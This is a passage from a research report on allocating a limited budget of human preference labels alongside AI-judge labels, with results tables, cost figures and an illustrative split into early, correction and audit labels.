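where $A$ is the information about human preferences if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. If $A = 10$, $D = 5$ and $C = 1$, then $I = 9.8$. If $C = 6$, it is only 2.8, because most of what looked like evidence about people could equally be evidence of bias. The method picks comparisons that keep this overlap small, and it gives more weight to preferences that would change which answers the final model gives.

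The researchers tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with 17 AI judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. The human labels were a separate sample, so the method chose only what the AI judge labeled. Regret, reported in thousandths, measures how far the resulting model's choices are from those of a reference model of human preferences.

| Labels added to the starting model | Regret | Accuracy at predicting human choices |
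|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human labels and the AI judge's most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Human labels and random AI-labelled pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human labels and informative pairs, ignoring bias in the choice | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Human labels and informative pairs, allowing for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Allowing for bias cut regret by 29% compared with ignoring it. But accuracy was only 0.05 points higher than with random pairs, a difference few users would notice. The regret figures also depend on a reference model that only estimates what people prefer. A clearer result is that picking the most uncertain pairs did much worse than picking at random. Using only the new human labels was worse still, probably because such small samples are noisy.

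The method also requires an initial estimate of how the judge differs from people. Du and colleagues got theirs from 8,575 earlier comparisons that both people and the judge had labelled, which they left out of the budget. At $1.30 each, those human labels would cost about $11,000, compared with $42 to $666 for the labels in the budget. In a simulation with 960 new human labels and 960 AI labels, allowing for bias gave worse results than ignoring it when earlier data was scarce. The two approaches did about equally well with 960 earlier comparisons, and allowing for bias did better with 1,920. A developer with only 1,000 human labels in total should probably use a simpler rule.

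### One way to divide 1,000 human labels

The following split is an illustration. None of the studies above tested it, and the exact numbers are guesses. At $1.30 per comparison, the labels would cost $1,300.

| Purpose | Labels | When | Which comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early definition | 300 | Before the AI judge starts | 200 from ordinary prompts, 100 on which rival rules disagree |
| Correction | 500 | Five batches of 100 during training | 400 likely errors and 100 random pairs, all from the current model |
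| Audit | 200 | After training | Random pairs from the finished model |

The early labels should cover ordinary prompts because we don't yet know which cases are doubtful. The other 100 would include pairs in which the more honest answer is the less confident one. The evidence for this part of the split is indirect. Hacohen and colleagues' results favour labelling typical examples first, and in the experiment with the AI clerk, a small share of clear counterexamples was enough to displace an earlier rule. No experiment in this report shows that 300 is the right number, or that these labels work better before AI feedback than after it.

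The correction labels have the strongest support. Wolf and colleagues found that comparisons of a newer model's answers were more useful than the same number of old comparisons, and RLTHF, CARE and CoAct did better with targeted labels than with random ones. Most of that evidence comes from simulated judges or questions with known answers. The closest evidence on schedules is *B-Pref*, where spreading labels evenly did slightly better than the alternatives in simulated robots.

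If the AI judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, 400 random checks would find about 80 errors. If targeting raised the error rate among the checked pairs to 60%, 400 targeted checks would find about 240. The 100 random pairs in the correction budget are meant to catch confident mistakes that the targeting rule misses.

If 20% of 50,000 AI labels are wrong, the dataset contains 10,000 mistakes. Correcting even 240 of them can help only if the model generalizes from the corrections. The 800 human labels used for training would make up 1.6% of that dataset. With 12,500 AI labels, which would cost about $125, they would make up 6%, close to the share in RLTHF's main experiments. A developer who wants the larger dataset could repeat the human labels, as RLTHF did, or train on them in a separate stage.

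The case for audit labels rests on ordinary statistics rather than on training experiments. As in the earlier check of a reward model, 200 random pairs give the agreement rate to within about seven percentage points. A problem that affects 2% of answers would almost certainly appear at least once in a sample of that size, but one that affects 0.2% would appear in only a third of such samples. The targeted correction labels can't replace this sample, because an error rate estimated from them would be 60% when the true rate is 20%. The audit labels also have to stay out of training, or the model could do well on them without improving elsewhere.

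The early labels can also change the rest of the plan. If the AI judge agrees with people on ordinary prompts but fails on most of the 100 pairs where the rules conflict, more AI labels will reinforce the wrong rule. The developer should then fix the judge's instructions or use some of the correction labels before the main AI-feedback stage. If the judge does well on both groups, the correction labels can wait until training has produced answers that people haven't seen.
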